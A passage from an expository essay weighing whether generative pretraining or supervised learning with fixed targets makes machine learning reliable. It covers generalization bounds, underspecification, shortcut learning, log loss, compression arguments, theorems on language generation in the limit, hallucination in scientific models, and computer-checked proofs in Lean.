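The finite-set formula that worked for 1,000 parameters gives absurd results for modern networks. Theorists call such bounds vacuous, which *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) defines as larger than the largest possible loss. For an error rate, that means anything above 100%. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports on a network with 4.2 million parameters that learned to read handwritten digits from 60,000 examples. The network misread 0.82% of the test images, while a classical upper bound on its error rate was 946.8%. The finite-set formula gives an even worse result, a margin of about 1,400 percentage points if each parameter has 8 bits.

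*A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes a 2019 result by Nagarajan and Kolter about bounds that must hold for every network in a set fixed in advance. Large networks can memorise random noise, so the set includes some that are perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. A bound loose enough to cover those networks gives no information about the useful ones, and more careful algebra would not solve this problem.

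Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, answers that a guarantee need not treat all networks alike. One can give each model h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to 1, and then replace ln|H| in the formula with ln(1/P(h)). Equal weights give the original formula. If simple models get larger weights, the margin is small whenever training finds a simple model, no matter how many complicated ones it could have found. In practice, simplicity can be measured by the size of the compressed file that stores the trained network. A network with a million parameters that compresses to 8,000 bits has almost the same margin as the 1,000-parameter model above.

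Wilson cites a bound of this type showing, with at least 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters has an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 images. The bound is informative but still loose, since Peng and Jin's classifier had an error rate under 5% on the same dataset when the labels were clean. Developers can also avoid the problem by checking the finished model on a held-out test set. The one-model version of the guarantee is then enough, whatever the size of the network, provided that nobody used the test set to choose the model.

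This defence of the theory weakens the contrast with generative models, because Wilson's theorem holds for any bounded loss, with or without labels. Vapnik had always treated estimating a distribution as one case of the same general problem, with −ln p as the loss. This loss has no upper limit, and *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) explains that unbounded losses need extra assumptions. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) nevertheless obtained the first informative bounds for large language models, by compressing the models heavily. A bound in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) guarantees that a compressed GPT-2 ranks a wrong next token first at most 89.4% of the time. This guarantee is weak, although random guessing among 50,000 tokens would be wrong 99.998% of the time.

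A generative model can therefore have a guarantee for its own objective. But no theorem shows that a model that predicts tokens well will do what the user wants, and this is the part of Sutskever's contrast that still holds. The best available substitute is that benchmark results tend to improve as next-token loss falls. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) notes that this trend holds for most individual tasks. However, the trend provides no error bound for untested tasks.

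### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Even a tight guarantee covers only average performance on data like the training data, so it can leave open which features a model relies on. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that score equally well on held-out data. In the earlier example of dogs with collars, a classifier that looks at ears and one that looks at collars could have identical test scores, and nothing in the training or the test would favour the one that looks at ears.

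Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of training data that reward the wrong feature. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on ink markings. Doctors had drawn these around lesions they believed to be cancerous, perhaps using information that was not in the picture. The best possible model of those pictures would have to use the ink, even though the ink would be missing if the network saw the patient before the doctor did. Every well-trained model should therefore fail in the same way. With underspecification, some models work and others don't, and the usual test doesn't show which ones work.

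To find out how common this is, the researchers trained sets of networks that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and other random steps. They gave the networks stress tests, which probe behaviour that ordinary test sets leave out. Some tests compare accuracy between groups of people, some use deliberately altered data, and some change a single detail of an input to see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. The researchers found networks with equivalent ordinary scores that behaved differently on the stress tests in all four areas they studied: image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

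These results are consistent with the guarantee, because the stress tests use data from other distributions, but they show that a fixed target determines less than it appears to. Generative learning has a similar problem. In Reizinger and colleagues' experiment, language models with the same minimal loss continued unfamiliar strings differently. A clear task makes the problem easier to deal with, though. People know that a cat in a collar is still a cat, so they can write a stress test for it and train against the failure. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that enforcing the required behaviour need not reduce ordinary accuracy.

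### Labels that stand in for something else

The guarantee also covers only how well a model predicts the labels, which may not match what its developer wants. Suppose an email provider counts a message as spam if the recipient clicked "report spam". Some people click it to get rid of newsletters they signed up for, so a filter trained on these clicks will learn to block some legitimate newsletters. The filter can have very low test error, and the guarantee that it predicts clicks will still be correct. But the provider wanted to block unsolicited mail, so it has optimised one objective while caring about another, which is what Sutskever described as the weakness of unsupervised learning.

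The gap is usually smaller than it is for a base model, since clicks are at least evidence about the question we care about. It is also easier to measure, because someone can check a few hundred messages by hand and count how often the click and the correct answer disagree. But the strength of the case for fixed targets still depends on how good the targets are, which no theorem about training and test error can establish.

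Accurate labels may not be enough when a person makes the final decision. Grote and colleagues point out that a doctor combines a model's prediction with other evidence and an independent judgement. A model that is right more often could still lead to worse treatment if doctors trust it in the wrong cases. Ideally, a randomised trial would test whether the model helps by comparing doctors' decisions with and without it.

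## The case that modelling the whole distribution makes learning reliable

A classifier can identify dogs in pictures just by their collars, but a generative model has to account for everything in the pictures, and some researchers expect this to make it more reliable. The case for modelling the whole distribution also draws on log loss, data compression, and a proof that producing correct examples can be easier than working out the rule behind them.

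### How a shortcut weakens the learning signal

Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. For a classifier with a sigmoid output and log loss, the size of each picture's gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. An untrained classifier gives each label a probability of about 0.5, so 1 − p starts at about 0.5 for every picture.

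Suppose 95% of the dogs in the training pictures wear collars and 95% of the cats do not. A classifier that relies on collars soon gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on most pictures, so the training signal from each of those pictures falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The few pictures that break the pattern each have a signal of 0.95, but a large network can memorise them individually without learning much about features such as ears.

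A generative classifier can't lower its loss much by learning about collars alone. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* tests this explanation on online comments labelled as toxic or not. The discriminative model's gradient quickly vanished on the comments that fitted the shortcut, while the generative model's gradient rose slightly during training. The generative classifiers also did better under distribution shift on all five benchmarks in the paper.

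A model that learns about ears can still use collars. Bayes' rule weighs each feature by how much more common it is under one label than the other, so how much each one counts depends on the data. In a simulation from the same paper, one reliable feature clusters around +1 or −1 depending on the label, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and a shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time. The generative classifier fits a bell curve to each class. With unlimited data, a typical value of the reliable feature would shift the log odds between the labels by 89, compared with 4.4 for the shortcut.

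If the standard deviation rises to 0.6, the reliable feature's contribution drops to 5.6, and the classifier would mislabel about 37% of the cases in which the shortcut indicates the wrong label. In the simulations with this larger standard deviation, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted data.

A bigger problem with applying this argument to chatbots is that the classifiers that avoided shortcuts were supervised, because they modelled the inputs separately for each label. The researchers also trained a model to predict a comment and then its label, which adds p(x) to the usual p(y|x). Its accuracy on the group of comments it handled worst was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% for p(y|x) alone and 61.4% for the generative classifier. A chatbot reads a question and then predicts an answer, so it resembles the model that gained nothing from adding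 p(x). The researchers describe sentiment analysis, code completion and reasoning as tasks that language models currently do discriminatively.

### Log loss favours true probabilities

Log loss makes exaggeration a bad trade. When "a cup of" continues with "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" otherwise, a model that gives "tea" a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.7 saves 0.25 each time "tea" occurs, but loses an extra 1.10 each time "coffee" does. More generally, if the true probability is p and the model's is q, the average loss is

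−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

If an outcome has true probability p and the model gives it probability q, the slope of the expected log loss with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q). This is zero only when q = p, where the expected loss is lowest. Statisticians call a loss that is minimised by the true probability a proper scoring rule. Many natural alternatives lack this property. One is the distance between the predicted probability of "tea" and the outcome (1 for "tea", 0 for "coffee"). If the true probability of "tea" is 0.7, predicting 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.42, while predicting 1 gives only 0.30, so the model does best by claiming certainty. Accuracy doesn't reward the true probability either, since it treats probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 alike.

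Training on log loss gives some reason to expect a model's probabilities to be well calibrated. This applies equally to a base model, which is trained on log loss at every token, and to a spam filter trained on log loss. Modelling the whole distribution therefore gives no further reason to expect good calibration.

Pretraining may still have a practical advantage. The training loss rewards true probabilities when the examples are fresh, but a classifier that goes through the same labelled emails many times can memorise them and then lower its loss by pushing every probability towards 0 or 1. A language model that is trained on most of its text only once has less opportunity to do this. A classifier with as many fresh labelled examples would have the same advantage, but few tasks have that many.

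The probabilities also reflect how often a claim appears in text, not how likely it is to be true. If 30% of the web pages that name Australia's capital wrongly give it as Sydney, a perfectly calibrated predictor of web pages will make the same mistake 30% of the time.

### Compressing unlabelled data and labels together

Sutskever's 2023 talk offered a reason why learning from unlabelled data should help with a separate task. The argument starts from the fact that predicting data and compressing it are equivalent. If a model gives the next token a probability p, a program can use that to store the token in about −log₂ p bits. With "tea" at 0.7 and "coffee" at 0.3, the program needs 0.51 bits for "tea" and 1.74 bits for "coffee". The average number of bits per token is the log loss in different units, so a model with a lower log loss produces smaller files.

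Let X be a large archive of unlabelled emails and Y a small set marked as spam or not. A good compressor should need no more space for X and Y joined together than for the two compressed separately, and less if they share any structure. For example, "free", "winner" and "prize" may tend to occur together in the archive. Once a few labels connect "free" with spam, the compressor can predict that the other two words also indicate spam, so it needs fewer bits for the remaining labels.

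The ideal compressor would shrink X to its Kolmogorov complexity, K(X), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs X. A million repetitions of "01" have very low complexity because a short loop can print them, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. An ordinary compressor's output can be shorter than K(X) by at most the length of the compressor's own code, because the decompressor and the compressed file can be combined into a program that outputs X.

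Sutskever used this to define success in terms of regret, which measures how much worse a method does than the best alternative. A learner with low regret has got nearly all the help with Y that X can provide. Low regret doesn't guarantee that X helps. If X is random noise, even the best learner gets nothing from it, but its regret is still zero.

*A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*, a blog post about the talk, gives the equation that connects this ideal to pretraining:

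K(X,Y) = K(X) + K(Y|X) + a term that grows only with the logarithm of K(X,Y)

Here K(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that outputs Y when it can read X. It exceeds K(Y) by at most a small constant, because the program can ignore X. Present networks cannot read an entire training set each time they make a prediction, but according to the equation, compressing X and Y together works almost as well as compressing Y with X at hand. Pretraining on X and then fine-tuning on Y roughly approximates this joint compression.

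According to the blog post, a program that reproduces the labels in Y without access to X has to contain all the weights of a network, plus corrections for the labels the network predicts badly. A program that can read X can be shorter because it can recreate most of the weights by training on X. It needs to contain only a short training procedure, a few adjusted weights and the corrections.

As evidence, Sutskever described an OpenAI model from 2020 that learned to predict the next pixel of an image. As its pixel predictions improved, its internal features became more useful for classifying images. The approach reached 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, though it did not quite match the best unsupervised methods of the time on ImageNet, a larger dataset.

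The main weakness of the argument is that no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity, since it would have to determine which programs eventually stop. Sutskever suggested that gradient descent on a large network is like a search through small programs, but admitted that the theory still needed a lot of hand-waving. The blog post adds that the theory ignores how long a program takes to run. A real network also has limited capacity and may use it on parts of X unrelated to Y, so modelling X could make its performance on Y worse.

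The number of bits limits the number of mistakes. Suppose a compressor predicts spam labels one at a time. Whenever it gives the correct label a probability of one half or less, storing that label takes at least one bit, so a compressor that stores 10,000 labels in 500 bits has made at most 500 wrong predictions. But nobody knows how many bits a real network will need until they test it on labelled data. The argument therefore partly explains why pretraining helps, but it doesn't provide an error bound in advance. It also assumes that there is a target Y to predict, so it is a stronger case for using unlabelled data alongside fixed targets than for dropping the targets.

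### Generating from a language without identifying it

In 1967, Mark Gold studied whether a learner can identify a language from correct examples alone. In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's setting but changed the learner's goal, and got a very different answer.

A "language" here is any infinite set of strings or numbers. An adversary secretly picks one from a known list of candidates and reveals its members one at a time, in any order, as long as every member eventually appears. It never shows anything outside the language or tells the learner whether a guess is right. In Gold's version, the learner guesses which language it is after each example, and succeeds if, from some point on, every guess is correct. Gold proved that this is impossible in general, even for regular languages, which a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise.

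*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) illustrates why with a family of candidate languages. One is the set of all integers. Each of the others consists of a starting integer and every integer above it, such as "0 upward" or "−1 upward". The adversary begins by showing 0, 1, 2 and so on. A successful learner must eventually guess "0 upward", because that could be the language. The adversary then shows −1 and continues upward from where it stopped until the learner guesses "−1 upward", then shows −2, and so on. If the learner never makes one of these guesses, it fails on the corresponding language. If it makes them all, the adversary ends up showing every integer, so the language is the set of all integers and the learner has guessed wrong infinitely often.

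Kleinberg and Mullainathan require the learner only to produce new members of the language, and allow a finite number of mistakes at the start. This task is easy for this family, and has infinitely many right answers rather than the single one that identification has. After seeing 5, the learner can output 6, and from then on it can always output a number larger than any so far. Every candidate that contains 5 also contains 6, so the learner never needs to find out where the language starts.

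Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation is possible for every countable list of candidate languages, meaning one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A learner that adopts the first candidate that fits the examples can fail. If "all integers" comes first on the list, no example will ever contradict it, so the learner might keep naming negative numbers when the language is "0 upward".

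Their method looks for critical candidates, which are those that fit all the examples so far and lie inside every earlier candidate that also fits them. Each critical candidate therefore lies inside the one before. The true language eventually becomes critical and remains so, because any earlier candidate that does not contain it lacks one of its members, and the adversary must eventually reveal that member, which rules the candidate out. At step t, the learner considers the first t candidates and generates from the last critical one. Once the true language is among the critical candidates, the last one is either the true language or a subset of it, so every output is valid. In the integer family, if the lowest number so far is −3, the learner ends up generating from "−3 upward", which is safe whatever the true language is.

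This guarantee is strong because it needs no assumptions about probability and holds for any order of examples. But it sets no limit on when the mistakes will stop, and the learner can't tell when they have. If the list of candidates is finite, some fixed number of examples is always enough, and *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) points out that this number depends on neither the target language nor the order of the examples.

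The number of examples needed can be enormous. If two candidate languages have exactly 1,000 strings in common, the adversary can show those first, and any new string the learner produces will then be wrong for at least one of the two. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study how large such overlaps can get. For n regular languages over two letters, each recognisable by a machine with s states, 2^(sⁿ) examples always suffice, and some lists of languages need nearly as many. With three languages and ten states each, the bound is 2^1000. Context-free languages are a richer class whose grammars allow nested structures such as matching brackets. For these, they prove that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient number of examples from the grammars, even for two languages. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) extends this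 result to noisy examples.

### Valid outputs can cover very little

A generator can satisfy Kleinberg and Mullainathan's definition while producing very little of the language. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a generator for English that produces "this generator is good", then "this generator is very good", adding another "very" each time. It never makes a mistake, but nobody would want to use it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original method has a milder form of the same problem, because it keeps moving to smaller subsets of the language to avoid mistakes.

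Requiring full coverage makes the task much harder. In the integer family, suppose the lowest number seen so far is −3. A generator that covers all the integers must be able to produce −4, which is invalid if the language is "−3 upward". A generator that never goes below −3 misses infinitely many members if the language is all the integers.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that this conflict holds generally for programs that write one token at a time, including language models. If a list of languages is not identifiable in Gold's sense, no such program can learn to produce only valid strings while remaining able to produce every unseen valid string. The proof is by contradiction. One can check whether a token-by-token program could ever output a given string. If the program's possible outputs matched the language exactly, a learner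 could use these checks to determine which strings belong to the language, and so identify it. This result complements an earlier proof by Kalai and Vempala that calibrated language models must hallucinate at some rate.

In *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, Kalavasis and colleagues remove the restriction to token-by-token programs. They also show that the task remains impossible for the regular languages even if the generator is allowed to miss a finite number of strings.

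The conflict is less severe if partial coverage is enough. In *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) put the strings of the language in a fixed order and measure what share of the first n the generator produces as n grows. They prove that for every countable list, a generator can eventually make no mistakes and still cover at least half of the language by this measure. No deterministic generator can guarantee more, because the adversary can reveal half of the strings before the generator produces them. For example, if the language is all the integers, the adversary can reveal 0, −1, −2 and so on, with only an occasional positive number, which leaves the generator with roughly the positive half. Cai and colleagues show that a randomised generator can raise the guarantee to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, if the adversary must fix its order without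 seeing the outputs.

A generator that covers half of a language overall can still leave large gaps. For example, a set that omits k consecutive numbers after 2^k, for every k, contains almost all of the positive integers, yet its gaps grow without limit. In *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) therefore measure coverage within every large region. If similar texts lie close together, as they do in the numerical representations that language models use, an empty region could be a whole topic that the generator never writes about. Kleinberg and Wei prove that, for some lists of languages, every generator that eventually stops making mistakes must leave arbitrarily large regions almost empty.

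Their follow-up, *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026), determines exactly how much local coverage is possible. When the strings lie along a line, the best guarantee can be any share from zero to one half, depending on the list of languages, and a single generator can achieve the best value for every language on the list. With two or more dimensions, doing as well as possible on one language may require doing worse on another, so a designer would have to decide which languages matter most.

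Another way to relax the problem is to let the generator make mistakes forever, but at a limited rate. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that this makes generation possible for some uncountable collections of languages. For one of them, the share of mistakes can shrink to zero even though their number keeps growing. Other collections require tolerating a particular error rate, and for one the adversary can prevent any given generator from ever producing a correct string.

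These results make it harder to use Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem as an argument for pretraining. The theorem allows a generator to avoid invalid texts by producing only a narrow range of valid ones, while log loss pushes a model towards breadth. If a model gives zero probability to a text that occurs, its loss is infinite. If it covers every valid text in the right proportions but puts 1% of its probability on invalid ones, its loss per text rises by only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. Training a model to fit the whole distribution therefore penalises it heavily for leaving out valid texts but only slightly for giving some probability to invalid ones.

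Kalavasis and colleagues prove in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that a learner can achieve both validity and full breadth for every countable list of languages if it also sees invalid strings marked as invalid. In the integer family, the learner can assume that the language is all the integers until it sees a number marked as invalid, then narrow its guess as it sees more. The paper suggests that feedback in post-training could play this role for language models, reducing hallucinations without making the outputs much less varied. However, someone has to judge which strings are invalid, and pretraining on plain text doesn't provide those judgements.

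## The case that reliability depends on how outputs are checked and used

A model that is often wrong can still be part of a reliable procedure if something catches its errors before anyone relies on them. On this view, neither generative nor supervised training alone determines how reliable a system is, because people rely on the whole procedure, including the checks.

Suppose 10% of a generator's outputs are correct, and a checker accepts all of the correct ones and one in a thousand of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 outputs, it accepts 1,000 correct ones and 9 wrong ones, so 99.1% of what it accepts is correct. A generator that is right 90% of the time gives less reliable results if its checker accepts all of the correct outputs but misses half of the errors. That checker accepts 9,000 correct outputs and 500 wrong ones, so 94.7% of what it accepts is correct. With a good checker, the main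 drawback of a weak generator is wasted time, since the checker rejects about nine in ten of its outputs.

### Judging errors against the world

Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, develops this view for scientific uses of generative models and begins with a definition. An output is a hallucination if it meets three conditions:

- It misrepresents its subject, when people read it in the usual way for outputs of that kind.
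- The misrepresentation is unintended, unlike the deliberate simplifications in many scientific models.
- It comes from the model's own generation, and not from the training data or the input.

The usual reading matters because people assume a photograph shows a particular thing. A generated picture of a cat misrepresents the world if people mistake it for a photograph, but someone who knows it was generated can still learn from it what cats look like. Under the third condition, an answer that repeats the web's mistake about Australia's capital is an error but not a hallucination, though a user would want a check to catch both.

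Rathkopf argues that models with complex outputs will always produce some hallucinations, for two reasons. First, no dataset is large enough to show which outputs are possible. For example, there are about 10^130 possible chains of 100 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. A model has to generalize to regions where it has almost no data, and some of those generalizations will be wrong. Second, real data often form separate groups, and a model may generate something that lies between them and corresponds to nothing real.

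Sparse data makes errors very likely, but it does not by itself prove that they are inevitable. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator is shown only part of an infinite language and still eventually stops making mistakes, but it does so by producing a narrow range of outputs. Few models would remain useful under that restriction, and language models are also subject to statistical lower bounds on hallucination.

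### Samples that fall between groups

The geometric problem is easy to see in small diffusion models. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (*Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, 2024) trained one on 50,000 numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3. When they drew 100 million samples from it, some fell in the gaps between clusters, where the true distribution has almost no probability. Fewer samples fell there when the researchers used more training data or widened a gap by moving the cluster at 3 to 4.

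A diffusion model removes noise in steps, and at each step it estimates the direction in which the data become more probable. That direction flips abruptly halfway between two clusters. A neural network learns a smoothed version of the flip, so samples near the middle are pushed only weakly toward either cluster, and some stay there. When researchers used the exact directions instead of the network's estimates, no samples landed between the clusters.

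Image models made similar errors. One was trained on pictures containing at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, but about 5% of the pictures it generated repeated a shape. Another, trained on 5,000 photographs of hands, generated some hands with extra or missing fingers.

Aithal and colleagues also built a filter for hallucinated samples. At every step, a diffusion model estimates the finished sample. This estimate soon settles for valid samples but keeps changing for hallucinated ones, so the filter discards samples whose estimate varies too much. On the artificial datasets, it removed 95–96% of the hallucinated samples and kept 95–98% of the valid ones, which would reduce the share of hallucinations among the pictures of shapes from 5% to about 0.3%. The filter did less well on 128 generated hands that the researchers had labelled by eye, removing 80% of the malformed ones and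 keeping 81% of the others. That would reduce the malformed share from 31% to about 10%.

Rathkopf objects to the standard behind this filter. Aithal and colleagues count an output as a hallucination if it has almost no probability under the data distribution. In science, a sample between known groups could be an error or a discovery, and a filter that keeps only samples that resemble known data would discard both.

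Rathkopf seems right about the standard, since a false output can also resemble the training data perfectly. But this filter might not discard discoveries, because it measures how uncertain the model's estimate is, which can differ from how unfamiliar the result is. Neither paper tests the filter on real discoveries.

### Known chemistry as a check on AlphaFold 3

Rathkopf proposes instead that outputs be checked against what scientists already know about the subject. AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and of the molecules that attach to them. Most stretches of a protein fold into a stable, compact shape, but disordered regions have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 3 generates structures by diffusion, and it sometimes produces a well-defined fold in a region that is actually disordered.

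According to Rathkopf, the developers first tried to prevent this by adding training examples generated by another model, AlphaFold-Multimer, which represents disordered regions as long, loose loops. This made hallucinations much rarer but did not eliminate them, so the developers also needed ways to catch the rest.

AlphaFold 3 therefore generates many candidate structures and ranks them. A part of the network called the confidence head estimates how far each candidate is from the structure an experiment would find. The ranking uses this estimate, but also lowers a candidate's score if atoms from different chains overlap heavily and raises it if more of the protein is exposed to the surrounding liquid, as disordered regions usually are. On data kept separate from training, the top-ranked structure became more accurate as the number of candidates grew, which is good evidence that the ranking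 favors more accurate structures.

The winning structure can still be wrong in places, so the confidence head also gives a score, called pLDDT, for the area around each atom. The developers confirmed that low scores pick out disordered regions in proteins outside the training set. A biologist can then rely on the high-scoring parts and treat a low-scoring fold with suspicion, but only if they look at the scores.

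AlphaFold 3 doesn't fit neatly into either of the earlier cases for reliability. It learns from experimentally determined protein structures, so it has a fixed target, but it still hallucinates. Its confidence head also learns from measured structures, so supervised learning provides part of the safeguard. The complexity of the output helps too, because a program can detect some of the ways a structure with thousands of atoms might break the rules of chemistry, but it can't check a bare label such as "binds" this way.

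### Hundreds of possible forecasts

Weather forecasters deal with uncertainty by simulating the weather many times from slightly different starting conditions, which produces a set of forecasts called an ensemble. Each simulation takes a lot of computation, and estimating the chance of a rare event such as a cyclone requires many of them. A system called SEEDS uses a diffusion model to generate many more forecasts from a few conventional ones, typically for an ensemble of 512.

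Each forecast in the ensemble is a map of weather that might occur, so Rathkopf counts it as a hallucination only if such weather is impossible. For example, warm air is lighter than cold air, so a column of warm air must be taller to produce the same drop in pressure. A generated map could break this rule even if its temperatures and pressures are each plausible on their own. SEEDS's developers ran a few checks of this kind, but there are too many possible inconsistencies to test for them all, and they acknowledge that some maps may be hallucinations.

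One impossible map in an ensemble of 512 changes the estimated chance of rain by at most 0.2 percentage points. But if 30% of the maps show rain, the chance of rain may not be 30%, because the maps depend on modelling choices and are not random samples of possible futures. The developers therefore correct for biases and compare the resulting probabilities with weather data held back from training. One of their measures is the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule, like log loss. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain).

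Rathkopf adds that impossible maps must be neither too common nor too similar to one another. If 50 of the 512 maps showed the same false storm, they would add almost 10 percentage points to its estimated probability. The argument is also weaker for rare events, which are a major reason for wanting large ensembles. An event with a 1 in 500 chance should appear on about one map, so a single hallucinated storm could double the estimate.

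### Why a good track record is not enough

Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that past success alone cannot justify scientists' trust in a deep learning model. The record of deep learning in general is weak evidence about any one model, and nobody has a full count of the failures. A model's own test score is more relevant, but D'Amour and colleagues found that models with equal scores can behave differently in use.

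Tests can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases has a 90% chance of not appearing in a test of 1,000. Many real datasets contain far more extreme cases than a bell curve would produce, so a test can miss many different ones. Scientists could examine how a simpler model works and predict where it would fail, but large networks are too opaque for that. These problems apply to both supervised and generative models.

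The philosopher Juan Durán proposes supplementing an algorithm's track record with other evidence of its reliability. Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. In *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, Durán extends this theory to opaque algorithms. Durán looks for evidence of an algorithm's reliability in technical tests, expert involvement, agreement with established science, and open debate among researchers about the results.

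Durán illustrates the limits of accuracy with a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to label ID photos as "criminal" or "non-criminal". They reported about 95% accuracy on some 1,850 photos. When they retrained the network on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence against overfitting. Although the network had a fixed target and high accuracy, Durán denies that it justifies any belief about whether someone is a criminal, because it has no connection to established knowledge about crime.

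In a contrasting case, a system made by the company BenevolentAI suggested the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. The suggestion fitted what biologists knew about how the virus enters cells. Other researchers warned that the drug might weaken patients' defences against viruses, and the two sides debated the evidence as laboratory tests continued. On Durán's account, this scrutiny helped justify taking the suggestion seriously.

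Durán leaves open how to weigh these kinds of evidence when they conflict, so the theory doesn't produce an error rate. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) also takes up the philosopher Paul Humphreys's objection that egregious errors count against an algorithm's reliability however rare they are. Another critic, Ramón Alvarado, argues that rigorous science requires knowing how and why a model fails. Rathkopf replies that scientists need to know the conditions in which errors occur and enough about the subject to catch them, but don't have to trace each error to its source inside the network.

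One could also say that AI only suggests hypotheses and that experiments provide the justification. Rathkopf attributes an argument of this kind to Duede and answers that discovery and justification are hard to separate. Scientists judge whether a model's outputs are reliable enough to guide further research before testing them.

### A proof that a computer can check

Mathematics provides the clearest recent example of an unreliable generator paired with a reliable checker. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's language model, Claude, and had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Language models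 make mistakes in far shorter arguments, yet the Lean community certified the proof as correct the next day.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks on the proof. The formal statement had to express the Riemann hypothesis correctly, and experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people confirmed that the code compiles without errors, and two tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, also accepted the proof.

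This leaves people with a short statement and its definitions to read, instead of 17 million lines. The computer check was also fairly quick. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one checker finished in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads.

A proof can pass Lean without establishing what readers think it does. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about AI-written proofs, gives the example of a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so the statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The post also discusses 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code, about 38 of which had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

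The checkers can also have bugs. In July 2026, a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture passed both Lean's official checker and a week-old version of an independent one. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the disproof exploited a different bug in each. For the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities also used two checkers that are mathematically guaranteed not to accept false proofs, as long as set theory is consistent.

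Such precautions matter more for harder problems. Suppose the checker that worked well at the start of this section, which accepts one wrong proof in a thousand, is used on a problem where only one attempted proof in a million is correct. The wrong proofs it accepts would outnumber the correct ones by about a thousand to one.

A Lean check also does not verify any plain-language explanation that comes with the code, so a formal theorem can be correct even if the written argument for it is not. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof.

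A supervised classifier trained on settled conjectures might also have labelled the Riemann hypothesis "true", but nobody could have verified the label by examining it. A proof is much harder to produce, but it contains everything needed to check it.

### Where good checks are missing

Rathkopf restricts the argument to subjects that scientists already understand well. Without that knowledge, they may be unable to build a reliable workflow around a generative model. Mathematics is unusual because a mechanical check can work even when the result is new and no person yet understands the proof.

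Many chatbot answers can't be fully checked by a program or quickly checked by a person. A program can confirm that the court cases cited in a legal memo exist, but not that the memo weighs them sensibly. A lawyer could judge that, though it might take almost as long as writing the memo.

Developers can use a second language model as the checker, but it may have learned the same mistakes as the generator from the same web pages. Suppose it accepts half of the wrong outputs from the generator that is right 10% of the time. Only 18% of the accepted outputs would be correct, compared with 99.1% for the stricter checker. To find out which kind of checker they have, developers need to test it on outputs that someone has already judged correctly by other means.

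## Whether fitting a distribution itself produces false statements

A language model can copy false statements from its training text, such as the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that a well-fitted model would produce falsehoods even if every sentence in that text were true. They published the argument in 2025 and revised it for *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

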